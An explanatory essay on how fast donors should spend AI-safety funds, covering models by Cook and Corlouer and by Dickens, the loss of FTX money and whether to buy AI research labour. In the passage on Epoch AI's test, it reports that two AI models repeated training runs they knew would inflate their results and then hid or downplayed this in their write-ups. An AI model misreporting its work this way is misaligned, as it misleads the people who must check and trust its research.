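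A donor may also hesitate to trust the AI systems doing the work. Manifund says that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds much like letting AI take over. This is a real problem for the part of the reserve meant to prevent misalignment, because the donor would be hiring systems that might themselves be misaligned. It is less serious for money meant to improve how the world goes once alignment is solved, which may explain why the plan appeals most to people who think that survival is fairly likely but a very good future is hard to achieve.

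The best AI labour might not be for sale. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, only about 20 trusted partners could use it for the first 12 days, in a preview controlled by the government. In an intelligence explosion, 12 days could be a large part of the period a donor had been saving for. A lab whose models are speeding up its research also has a strong reason to keep its computing power for itself. It can set some aside for its own safety team, but an outside donor has no claim to any of it. Buying capacity in advance would help, but the donor would have to spend part of the reserve early and guess which chips and models will matter.

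Even a donor who could buy whatever they wanted would need to know when to start. A clear signal that transformative AI is close, often called a fire alarm, would settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is probably the closest thing to one so far, and it shows how unclear the signal can be. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimated doubling in the rate of progress had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A patient donor could reasonably wait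 if the true figure were at the low end, but should probably have started hiring in October if it were at the high end.

### Whether AI can do the research

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper on this method. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to invent a new method that beat a strong existing baseline.

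Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35 percent if we ignore that its method made training much slower. Sol also seems to have reached its result by copying older methods it knew. Newer models that had probably seen the original paper in training did better but still fell short of the human method.

For someone planning to buy research, the write-ups are as worrying as the scores. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. The transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of buying it.

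In July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found a similar weakness using a different design in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting changes in the data fed to a model for tables. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed Claude's results as they would a conference submission, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

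The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early ideas resembled those the human authors started with, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on.

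Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000, although the instructions encouraged them to use it, so a larger reserve would not have helped these two projects. The agents lacked the judgment to see that the work wasn't good enough and needed a new approach.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own methods. Still, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures. Models also did poorly in other tests. In November, METR had models design new evaluations for AI systems, which is work a safety funder would want to buy. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse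 than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a bad sign for the plan to buy AI work on population ethics.

On ordinary research work, the best models are closer to being useful employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and the best models averaged 65 percent. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in a later round, which included newer models, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

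A defender of the reserve can answer that it would be spent on later models, not these. Progress has been fast, especially on tasks with a clear score. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. And if AI stays bad at open-ended research, the intelligence explosion may not happen soon either, so the donor would have lost little by waiting.

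That answer works only if AI gets good at safety research before, or at the same time as, it starts to speed up everything else. Evidence from 2026 suggests it might not. METR thinks AI is already responsible for most of a large speed-up at one lab, while agents still fail at designing evaluations and judging arguments. Labs may be able to make a lot of progress by improving things they can measure. In its summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the Kirgis team doubts that this leads to explosive progress. If it does, though, a donor could reach the most dangerous months and find that the AI labour on offer is good at measurable tasks but not at safety research.

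The same summary points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If AI does half the work of a project a hundred times as fast, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. To make the project go ten times as fast, AI would have to do about 91 percent of the work at that speed. Funders can partly get around this limit by paying for many projects at once, but then somebody has to decide which of them succeeded.

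At $3,000 of model use each, $30 million would pay for 10,000 projects like the two in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al.), excluding GPU time. Careful review took the study's experts days per paper. At two days each, reviewing 10,000 papers would take 20,000 working days, or nearly seven weeks from each of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers in the field. AI reviewers might do some of this work, since they raised many of the same problems as the human experts. But the agents' self-review never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and because both papers were bad, nobody knows whether it would recognise a good one.

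The tenfold multiplier can also support early spending. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two ways human and AI work might combine. If they add up, research by people today will be small compared with what AI produces later, and a donor should save. If human skill multiplies what AI can do, because people have to direct the systems and judge their output, research experience gained today could be worth ten times as much in the critical period. Someone who has spent three years on a problem can supervise AI systems working on it much as a professor supervises graduate students.

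MacAskill divides a donor's options into ordinary giving, investing to give later, and spending now on whatever will let them give more, faster and better at the critical point. He thinks the third will often look best. Manifund replies that the third option is hard to distinguish from ordinary giving. For example, a grant that pays a young interpretability researcher in 2027 funds some research that year, and it may also provide one of the people who can judge, in 2029, which of 10,000 AI-written papers are good.

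## A model of how fast a safety fund should be spent

A donor who wants to spend some of a safety fund now and save some for the takeoff needs to know what share to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate this share in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of AI, published the article on 24 October 2022, with a program that lets readers enter their own assumptions. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5 percent of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3 percent.

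Their inputs are now badly out of date. The method is still worth working through, because it makes clear which assumptions decide the answer.

### The equations

The model has a single funder who controls all the money meant for AI risk. The funder can spend it on research or influence, or leave it invested. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the funder's control over how companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). That influence could come from personal contacts at a lab or from a law. The arrival of AGI is the deadline in the model.

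M is the funder's money, R is the stock of research and I is the stock of influence. The funder spends x a year on research and y a year on influence. A prime mark means the change per year.

M′ = r·M − x − y

R′ = x^a · R^m − u·R

I′ = c · y^b · I^n − w·I

In the first equation, the fund grows at the rate of return r and shrinks by what the funder spends. In the second, x^a is the research the year's spending buys. The exponent a is between 0 and 1, so each further dollar in the same year buys less than the one before. Through the term R^m, existing research makes new research cheaper (m above zero) or more expensive (m below zero), and u is the rate at which research goes out of date. The influence equation works the same way, with b, n and w in place of a, m and u. It also has a factor c, which falls as more groups compete to influence the same developers.

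Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ describes how well research and influence can replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is far below zero, preparedness depends on whichever is scarcer, so excellent research does little good when no lab will listen. Cook chose 0.3. He thinks the problem is mainly technical, but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing the developers.

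The chance that things go well if AGI arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds, and l sets how steep the curve is. More preparation barely helps far below S₀, helps a great deal near it, and adds little far above it, where the odds are already high. The article's technical description leaves out the reciprocal and prints 1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)), which is always greater than 1 and so can't be a probability. A simplified system in the same appendix has the right form.

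The funder wants to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−d·t) dt

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t and d is the discount rate, mostly for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. U is therefore the overall chance of success, with later successes marked down.

### How optimal control finds the schedule

Optimal control is the mathematics of choosing a whole path over time instead of a single number. It assigns each stock a value at each moment, which is how much one more unit of money, research or influence would add to U. On the best path, the last dollar spent on research adds as much to U as the last dollar spent on influence or a dollar left in the fund. If research added more, the funder could raise U by moving a dollar there.

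The value of an extra unit of money, research or influence also has to change consistently over time. A dollar in the fund falls in value at the rate of return, because a dollar held earlier has longer to grow. (The article omits the usual minus sign from its equations for these changes.) The funder knows the starting amounts of money, research and influence. By the end of the period, the money should have run out and more research or influence should be worth nothing. A computer then searches for a path that satisfies the conditions at both ends.

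A stripped-down version can be solved by hand. Suppose only research matters, each unit of it adds the same amount to the chance of success, AGI has a constant chance h per year of arriving, and the return is constant. The best plan is then to spend a fixed share of the fund each year:

share = (h + d − a·r) / (1 − a)

If a is close to zero, the share is h + d, which is Ramsey's rule with the chance of AGI arriving included in the discount rate.

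With a = 0.3, a return of 8.5 percent and a discount rate of 2 percent, an even chance of AGI within eight years (about 8.7 percent a year) gives a spending share of about 12 percent. An even chance within 28 years gives about 3 percent. In the full model, the recommended share is at least 25 percent in the first case and at least 5 percent in the second, so a good part of the spending it supports must come from factors the short formula leaves out. One is probably the rising price of influence, which makes it better to buy early.

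### The inputs

The program has about 40 inputs, which Cook estimated himself. He said he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The table gives the inputs that matter most, with the ranges he was 90 percent confident in.

| Input | Best guess | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed to AI risk | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Growth of the fund at first | 20% a year | 5% to 40% |
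| Growth of the fund eventually | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% |
| Research exponent (a) | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Influence exponent (b) | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Half-life of research | 23 years | 3.5 to 69 years |
| Half-life of influence | 2.8 years | 3 months to 4.6 years |
| Discount rate (d) | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% |

With these exponents, doubling research spending in a year produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling influence spending produces 1.15 times as much new influence. Influence also becomes more expensive over time. Cook estimates that a dollar in 2022 bought 60 percent as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2 percent as much.

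Influence fades at 25 percent a year because the labs a funder has influence over can fall behind others. After three years, a funder keeps e^(−0.25 × 3), or about 47 percent, of the influence it bought. Research fades at 3 percent a year, so about 91 percent would be left after the same period.

Because the exponent is low, waiting until the last moment to buy influence is a poor plan, even for a funder who knows when AGI will arrive. Suppose a funder has $100 million for influence and AGI arrives in five years. If we ignore interest, competition and the value of existing contacts, spending $20 million a year leaves the funder with 2.3 times as much influence as spending everything in the fifth year, even after the early purchases have faded. For research the figure is 2.9.

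The model therefore favours steady spending largely because it assumes that a field can't use a sudden, large increase in funding well. It also assumes that research is equally valuable whenever the funder buys it, except that it slowly loses relevance. If late research were ten times as valuable as early research, as Christiano guessed, that would easily outweigh the factor of 2.9, and this comparison would favour waiting.

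### Spending rates in nine cases

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three sets of timelines and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium one and 4 percent in the hard one. The table shows the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the improvement in U over a plan that spends a constant 2 percent on research and 2 percent on influence.

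| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 6–8% (6%) | 5–9% (2%) |

The bottom row shows ranges because different passages of the article give different figures. In every case, spending is split about evenly between research and influence this decade. Later, spending on influence falls faster than spending on research because influence has become so expensive.

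The improvements are relative, so if the constant plan had a 10 percent chance of success, a 39 percent improvement would raise it to about 14 percent. If real, that would still be an enormous effect for a change in a budget. The constant plan also spends faster than funders were spending. Cook and Corlouer estimate that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, spent at most 2.6 percent of its AI money in 2021. The best schedule is generally only 5 to 15 percent better than spending exactly what the fund earns.

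In the table, a harder problem raises the best spending rate when the median is 2030 but lowers it when the median is 2040 or 2050. A funder with decades to go can let the money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

A second version of the model deals with skills, people and trust instead of money. A group can build up this capacity or use it on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value, such as asking a policymaker for a favour. With a median AGI date of 2030, the group should use 5 to 10 percent of its capacity a year. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it should use up to about 3 percent. Use peaks only after the single most likely year for AGI, because the model assumes that capacity grows by 40 percent a year at first and 20 percent later, so it is still growing faster than the chance of AGI arriving is falling. Cook and Corlouer also note that their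 timelines put very little probability on the first few years, and that a realistic chance of early AGI would raise early use.

### When the model recommends saving

In the model, saving for the possibility that AGI comes late is only occasionally the best choice for a funder who expects it soon. For saving to be best, the chance of success has to be very low now and start to rise steeply at a level of preparedness that can be reached within a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either not matter much or not become too much more expensive.

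In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median date for AGI is 2030, but the present chance of success is only 0.1 percent. At that point on the S-curve, an extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success by about 1/250 as much as it would at the midpoint. Work in the next few years is therefore nearly worthless if AGI comes soon, so it makes sense to save for scenarios where there is time to reach the steep part of the curve. If the present chance is 10 percent, the curve is less than three times as steep at the midpoint as it is now, and waiting gains much less.

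So someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless on short timelines has a reason to hold money back, even if they're sure the timelines are short. That reason applies only if they can reach the steep part of the curve. A funder who will remain on the flat bottom of the curve for the rest of the century should spend at a fairly steady rate.

In the model, the best strategy can also be to bet on early arrival, even when the median is as late as 2050. This happens if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades fast or soon becomes expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought this bet deserved more investigation because a funder who waits can't make it later.

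### The fire alarm

The nine cases assume that nobody gets a clear warning. Cook and Corlouer also modelled a fire alarm, after which the funder knows exactly how long is left. They guessed that the alarm would give half a year's warning, based on the lead that a careful lab holding back an AGI it had built might have over a less careful one. They assumed that a funder could spend only about a tenth of the fund in that half year, since some assets are slow to sell and the funder might doubt that the alarm was real.

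Even so, U rose by 36 percent. A longer alarm, in which the funder spends 20 percent of the money over a year, raised U by 56 percent. An alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it went off, which is surprising because one would expect a funder who knows that a warning is coming to save for it.

This is probably partly because they expected money to buy very little research in the emergency. They set the research exponent at 0.05 for the alarm period, so doubling the spending would yield only about 4 percent more research. They thought people would panic, labs would shut out outsiders, and the most useful work would have to happen inside secure buildings. But they also assumed that earlier work makes emergency work more productive, so that doubling the research done before the alarm yields 23 percent more new research during it. On those assumptions, the way to prepare for an alarm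 is to build up the stock of research early.

Other assumptions could reverse this result. Cook later ran a version in which money works as well after the alarm as before it, and remarked that removing the alarm would probably make the recommended spending *faster*. The fire alarm result is therefore not a good argument for spending early if a donor shares Forethought's view that AI labour will make money far more useful in the critical period.

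This part of the model also contains a mistake. Cook later wrote in a forum comment that it is "subtly problematic", as Phil Trammell had pointed out, and that he had never computed corrected results. The value of spending after the alarm relative to spending before it depends on the units of money. For a funder spending $400 million a year, if money is measured in millions, emergency spending gives 400^0.05, or 1.35, and ordinary spending gives 400^0.3, or 6.0, so emergency spending buys less than a quarter as much research. If money is measured in billions, the results are 0.4^0.05, or 0.96, and 0.4^0.3, or 0.76, so emergency spending buys more. The 36 and 56 percent figures are therefore not reliable, but the error doesn't affect the nine main cases, which have no alarm.

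### What accurate timelines are worth

Because the best spending rate depends so much on timelines, a funder might want to pay for better forecasts first. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, December 2022) uses the model to estimate the value of better forecasts. Cook compared a forecast of short timelines (median 2027) with one of medium timelines from the prediction site Metaculus (median 2039).

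A funder who went from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one, and changed the schedule to match, would gain about 40 percent in U. A funder who went the other way would gain about 20 percent. These figures come from the article's summary, but according to its analysis, the largest gains go to people who were wrongly confident in short timelines, so it's not entirely clear which mistake is worse.

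Moving from 40 to 60 percent confidence in the short forecast has almost no effect on how well the funder does, and changes of less than 10 points have little or no effect at any starting level of confidence. This is somewhat reassuring for donors who can't keep up with the forecasts. But in 2022 even the short forecast left about five years, and a two-year shift matters more when the expected date is only two years away.

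Cook concluded that the community was spending less than even the medium forecast justified, so people with different timelines could agree that it should spend more. This conclusion holds up better than the percentages.

### The fortune that disappeared

Cook and Corlouer based their estimate of the money available on the wealth of the effective altruism movement. They counted $8.2 billion belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and $7.1 billion from everyone else. They assumed roughly 15 percent of the total would go to AI risk and rounded the result down to $4 billion.

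Bankman-Fried's share was 53 percent of the total. On 11 November 2022, 18 days after the article came out, FTX filed for bankruptcy. Daily Maverick reported in *Bankman-Fried’s Assets Plummet From $16 Billion to Zero in Days* (2022) that he had been worth almost $16 billion at the start of that week. The staff of his Future Fund, which had been one of the field's largest new funders, quit the day before the filing. They warned in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to.

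The loss reduced two of the inputs, the starting money and the growth rate. Losing slightly more than half the starting money lowers U by only about a third, because early dollars do the most good. Half the money would still give 69 percent of the original U. Cook had arrived at a growth rate of 20 percent a year by comparing $10 billion in 2015 with $32.3 billion in mid-2022. Without Bankman-Fried, the second figure is $15.3 billion, and growth falls to about 6 percent a year.

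In the model, a smaller fund and slower growth both lower the best spending rate, although it stays above what the community was spending. (The short formula gets the effect of growth backwards, probably because it ignores the S-curve and the fact that a funder who expects to be much richer has less need to save.) So after a disaster that wiped out much of the money being held, the model's best spending rate would have fallen, and the remaining funders would have had to hold more of their money to follow it. This result is possible because in the main version of the model, money grows smoothly and can never disappear.

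The break-even rule can include the risk that a fund's owner is ruined. If that risk is 10 percent a year, the chance of still having the money after three years is 0.729, and the three-year growth factor at a 7 percent annual return drops from 1.225 to 0.89. The return then no longer justifies waiting, even if there is no chance of AGI arriving first.

The Future Fund had granted about $31 million to AI work. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a tenth of a $16.6 billion fortune was meant for AI. If so, the fund would have granted about $200 million in a year at 12 percent, the model's annual rate for medium difficulty and a 2040 median. The field might not have kept all of it, since a bankruptcy estate can try to recover recent gifts, but much of it would already have paid for research.

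FTX also owned one of the best investments a safety donor could have made. It had put $500 million into Anthropic for about 8 percent of the company, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. The estate got permission to sell the stake to repay customers, and Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported one large sale. By May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026). At that valuation, 8 percent would be worth $77 billion. FTX's stake would be worth less because new shares dilute old ones, but it might still have exceeded everything Cook and Corlouer had counted.

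A defender of saving could cite this as an example of the returns from waiting. But an owner has to stay solvent to collect those returns, and FTX lost a good investment along with the bad ones because of its debts. The independent foundations that MacAskill and Davidson have in mind would help protect against this, provided the donor actually hands over the assets while they are still worth something.

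### Forty guesses at once

At the end of November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation to deal with some of the uncertainty. It draws nearly all the inputs at random from ranges, many times over, and searches for the plan that does best on average. In this version the return on investments also varies, so the fund can shrink.

The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. When the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until then and 6 percent afterwards. Cook warned that the simulation used few samples.

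These rates are much lower than most of those in the nine cases, and the bottom of the range is 4 percent, the same rate as the plan that the best schedules were said to beat easily. A plan that has to work across many possible worlds can't also be the best plan for the urgent ones. The simulation still supports the claim that 3 percent was too low, but a funder who was unsure about everything would have had little reason to raise its spending to 30 percent.

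Thirty percent of $4 billion is $1.2 billion a year. That is about eleven times the combined total of Open Philanthropy's $80 million in AI risk spending in 2021 and the Future Fund's $31 million. The model assumes ordinary diminishing returns, so eleven times the spending buys about twice the research. However, funders in 2022 were short of good projects and of people to vet them, as Cook and Corlouer say. They thought returns might diminish less once grantmakers had seeded new organisations, but the program can't represent this. Allowing for it would probably mean spending on capacity first and increasing the spending rate later.

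They thought the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines, was its assumption that nobody else does any safety research. If universities and labs will solve most of the problem, the funder's schedule makes little difference, and if they will do almost nothing, leaving them out of the model is harmless. The difficult cases are in between, where a grant might mainly bring forward work that someone else would have done a few years later.

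In the model, the funder also can't change when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer expected this assumption to matter little for short timelines, because they doubted that funders could delay AGI by much. But for someone whose main hope is a law that slows development, the model leaves out most of the reason to buy influence.

Even with the right inputs, the program may not find the best schedule. The equations have no exact solution, and the search can settle on a schedule that is better than similar ones but worse than a very different one. The results are also hard to check because the text is inconsistent. For medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the results table puts the gain over constant spending at 14.9 percent, while the discussion puts it at about 30 percent. The model also assumes a single funder, which leaves out what Trammell considers the central difficulty, that real donors each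 respond to what the others do.

### The same question with 2026 inputs

Nobody seems to have published a run of the model with inputs from 2025 or 2026. Cook had hoped to write a follow-up assuming less money and shorter timelines, but he doesn't appear to have done so. He has since said he leans towards more aggressive giving, because he thinks capital will most likely be useless after AGI.

The short formula gives roughly tenfold different spending rates for two donors who agree about everything except timelines. Ord's one-in-five chance within five years is about 4.5 percent a year, which gives a spending rate of about 6 percent. The low end of the AI Futures Project's range, a 35 percent chance within roughly a year, gives a rate of about 60 percent.

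The amount of money available has changed just as much. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, only part of which will go to AI safety. At Cook's growth rates, an unspent fund would grow to a little under four times its original size over a decade, while Forethought considers 10 to 100 times plausible.

Newer models are simpler or answer a different question. Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much a whole society should spend, but not when a donor should spend. He finds that at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, calculates a schedule for spending his own savings that starts at about 20 percent a year for a median of seven years, without counting investment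 returns.

An earlier and more elaborate model by Dickens gave a very different answer. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* the best spending rate never went above 5 percent a year, even with short timelines. One important difference is that money left over after AGI still had value in Dickens's model, while Cook and Corlouer's funder gets nothing for it.

The two sides in the 2026 argument over saving differ on the same assumption. Manifund wants a large donor to give 30 to 50 percent before 2030, which is roughly 9 to 15 percent of the present budget a year and close to the model's rates for a 2040 median. MacAskill's 5 percent is about 1.5 percent a year, less than the community was spending when Cook and Corlouer said it was spending too slowly. His figure makes sense only if a dollar can still do a great deal of good during or after the intelligence explosion,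 and no change to the model's timelines would produce it.

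## One donor's fund and what other donors will do

Michael Dickens earned a lot of money at a tech startup and put much of it in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money committed to charity until the donor decides which charities should get it. He now earns very little, so the fund may hold most of what he will ever donate. In May 2026 he built a simple model to work out how much of the fund to give away each year, given that AI might soon make the money useless.

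### Equal gifts until an unknown date

Dickens assumes his money will stop mattering at the singularity, when AI transforms the world. If he knew it was five years away, he would give 20 percent of the fund each year, and if it was ten years away, 10 percent. He would spread the money evenly because early gifts can have compounding effects while later gifts benefit from better information, and he isn't sure which matters more.

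Diminishing returns lead to the same rule. Moving a dollar from a year with large gifts to a year with small ones increases total research until giving in the two years is equal. With Cook and Corlouer's research exponent of 0.3, two gifts of $10,000 in different years buy about 1.6 times as much research as one gift of $20,000.

To allow for an uncertain date, Dickens divides the fund among the possible dates in proportion to their probability, and spreads each part evenly up to its date. The share to give in year n is then

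share(n) = sum of p(T) / T over every possible date T from year n onwards

where p(T) is the probability that the singularity comes after T years. If five and ten years are equally likely, half the fund goes out at 20 percent a year and the other half at 10 percent. He therefore gives 15 percent of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5 percent in each of the next five. This is close to the best plan under ordinary diminishing returns. With the exponent of 0.3, the plan that does the most expected good gives 14.6 percent a year and then 5.4 percent.

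With a median forecast of seven years, Dickens calculates a first gift of around 20 percent of the fund, followed by smaller ones. He tried a log-normal forecast, in which half the median is as likely as twice the median, and a Pareto forecast, which gives more probability to very late dates and, in his version, none to dates before year three. A hand calculation using the Pareto forecast with no end date gives only 15 percent, so his higher figure may partly reflect the final year he set to keep the simulation finite.

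The table applies the rule to two other forecasts, each simplified to five equally likely dates. The short forecast has a median of three years. The broad one, which roughly follows Ord's, has a median of 12 years.

| Part of the fund | Short forecast: years | Gift per year | Broad forecast: years | Gift per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 1 | 20.00% | 3 | 6.67% |
| Second fifth | 2 | 10.00% | 7 | 2.86% |
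| Third fifth | 3 | 6.67% | 12 | 1.67% |
| Fourth fifth | 5 | 4.00% | 30 | 0.67% |
| Last fifth | 15 | 1.33% | 100 | 0.20% |
| **Total in the first year** | | **42%** | | **12%** |

The donor with the short forecast gives 42 percent of the fund in the first year, 22 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. The donor with the broad forecast gives 12 percent a year for three years and then 5.4 percent a year for four. More than half of this donor's first gift comes from the fifth of the fund assigned to the three-year date. Early dates have a large effect on the size of the gifts, so this donor gives more than a twelfth of the fund in the first year even though the forecast's median is 12 years.

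Dickens advises recalculating before each gift, since another year without a singularity is new information. But recalculating changes the plan even when nothing unexpected has happened. In the example with two dates, a donor who reruns the rule every year gives away 85 percent of the fund in the first five years instead of 75 percent, because each new calculation divides all the remaining money between the two dates again, including money the donor had set aside for the later one.

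The rule also leaves out investment returns. A commenter thought that funds betting on AI might reasonably return 50 to 100 percent a year. Dickens, who generally assumes 5 percent after inflation, replied that shares tend to do worse than the market after three to five very good years. At a 50 percent return, a donor who wanted to make seven equal annual gifts would have to give 35 percent of the fund in the first year, because growth would pay for most of the later gifts. If doubling a year's gift always adds the same amount of good, it's better to give a seventh of the fund in the first year and let the later gifts grow.

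### Money left over after a safe arrival

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) finds much lower spending rates using a model in which money is still useful after AGI. In the model, all the donors to AI safety decide together once a decade how much to spend on research, and they invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If they have funded too little research when it arrives, everyone dies and the outcome is worth zero. Otherwise, the outcome is worth the logarithm of the money they have left.

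| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| One decade away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | a peak of about 3% a year |
| A century away | nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Valuing leftover money lowers the best spending rate because each dollar spent on research makes survival more likely but leaves less money to use afterward, which makes survival worth less. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade. With short timelines and low investment returns, the best plan was to spend the entire remaining budget at once, usually in or just before the most dangerous decade.

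Suppose donors have $10 billion and a 50 percent chance of surviving, and are considering spending half the money on research. If the model counts money in billions, survival is worth ln 10, or 2.30, before the spending and ln 5, or 1.61, after it. The research is worth buying only if it raises the chance of survival to at least 71.5 percent. If the model counts in single dollars, the two logarithms are 23.0 and 22.3, and the chance has to rise only to 51.6 percent. The unit changes the answer because it determines how much worse extinction is in the model than survival with a small fund. The 3 and 5 percent rates therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

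William Kiely objected in the comments that leftover money should hardly count. He argued that if a friendly AGI can prevent later catastrophes, humanity gets an enormous future whether or not donors have a few billion dollars left, so donors should simply maximise the chance of reaching that future. Kiely suggested dividing the money into a fund for AI safety and a fund for other causes, each with its own spending schedule. Dickens replied that he had no firm view of the world after AGI. He mainly wanted to know whether shorter timelines mean faster spending, and thought the result would be more convincing in a model where money had another use.

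Kiely's objection is a good reason not to use the 2021 rates as a budget. Money may still be valuable after a safe arrival, as Forethought believes, but few donors would accept a 20-percentage-point reduction in the chance of survival to keep $5 billion. Dickens's 2026 model drops the assumption, and the finding that shorter timelines mean faster spending holds with or without it.

After another commenter asked about recruiting, he also applied the 2021 model to people instead of money. He assumed that the field had 1 percent of the labour it would need, that recruiting returned 20 percent a year and that the median date for AGI was 2050. In the model, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050, then put about 30 percent of each decade's labour into research. This plan leaves an even chance that AGI arrives before any research has begun. That risk is presumably acceptable in the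 model because such a small field would almost certainly fail anyway.

### Timing for one donor and for the field

The 2021 model sets a budget for all donors to AI safety together, while the 2026 rule covers a single account. Phil Trammell thinks this difference changes the kind of problem a donor has to solve. Commenting on Cook and Corlouer's single-funder model, he wrote that someone who controls the whole budget can look for the best schedule, but someone who controls only part of it is in a game with the other donors, who may respond to that person's decisions. Such a game soon becomes too hard to solve as the model gets more realistic. Trammell allowed that treating AI safety donors as a single funder might be a close enough approximation, and Cook thought it was, because the donors share a goal.

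It is a poor approximation for someone in Dickens's position. Diminishing returns depend mostly on what the whole field spends, and one person's fund barely changes that. He therefore has little reason to give the same amount each year, unless he supports organisations so small that his money is a large part of their income. If the field will be short of money in some years and rich in others, he should give when it is short.

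*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) gives a simple example. A small donor has $200,000 for a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year, whatever happens. If the donor starts with an even split and moves next year's $100,000 to this year, this year's funding rises by 9 percent and next year's falls by 1 percent. The table shows the good done by each plan, counting a doubling of one year's funding as 1, and includes the reverse case.

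| Small donor's plan | Others give $1 million, then $10 million | Others give $10 million, then $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| All this year | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Half each year | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All next year | 0.03 | 0.26 |

When the large donors give late, giving everything now does about nine times as much good as waiting. The single donor would need a fund of more than $9 million before it made sense to keep any of it for next year.

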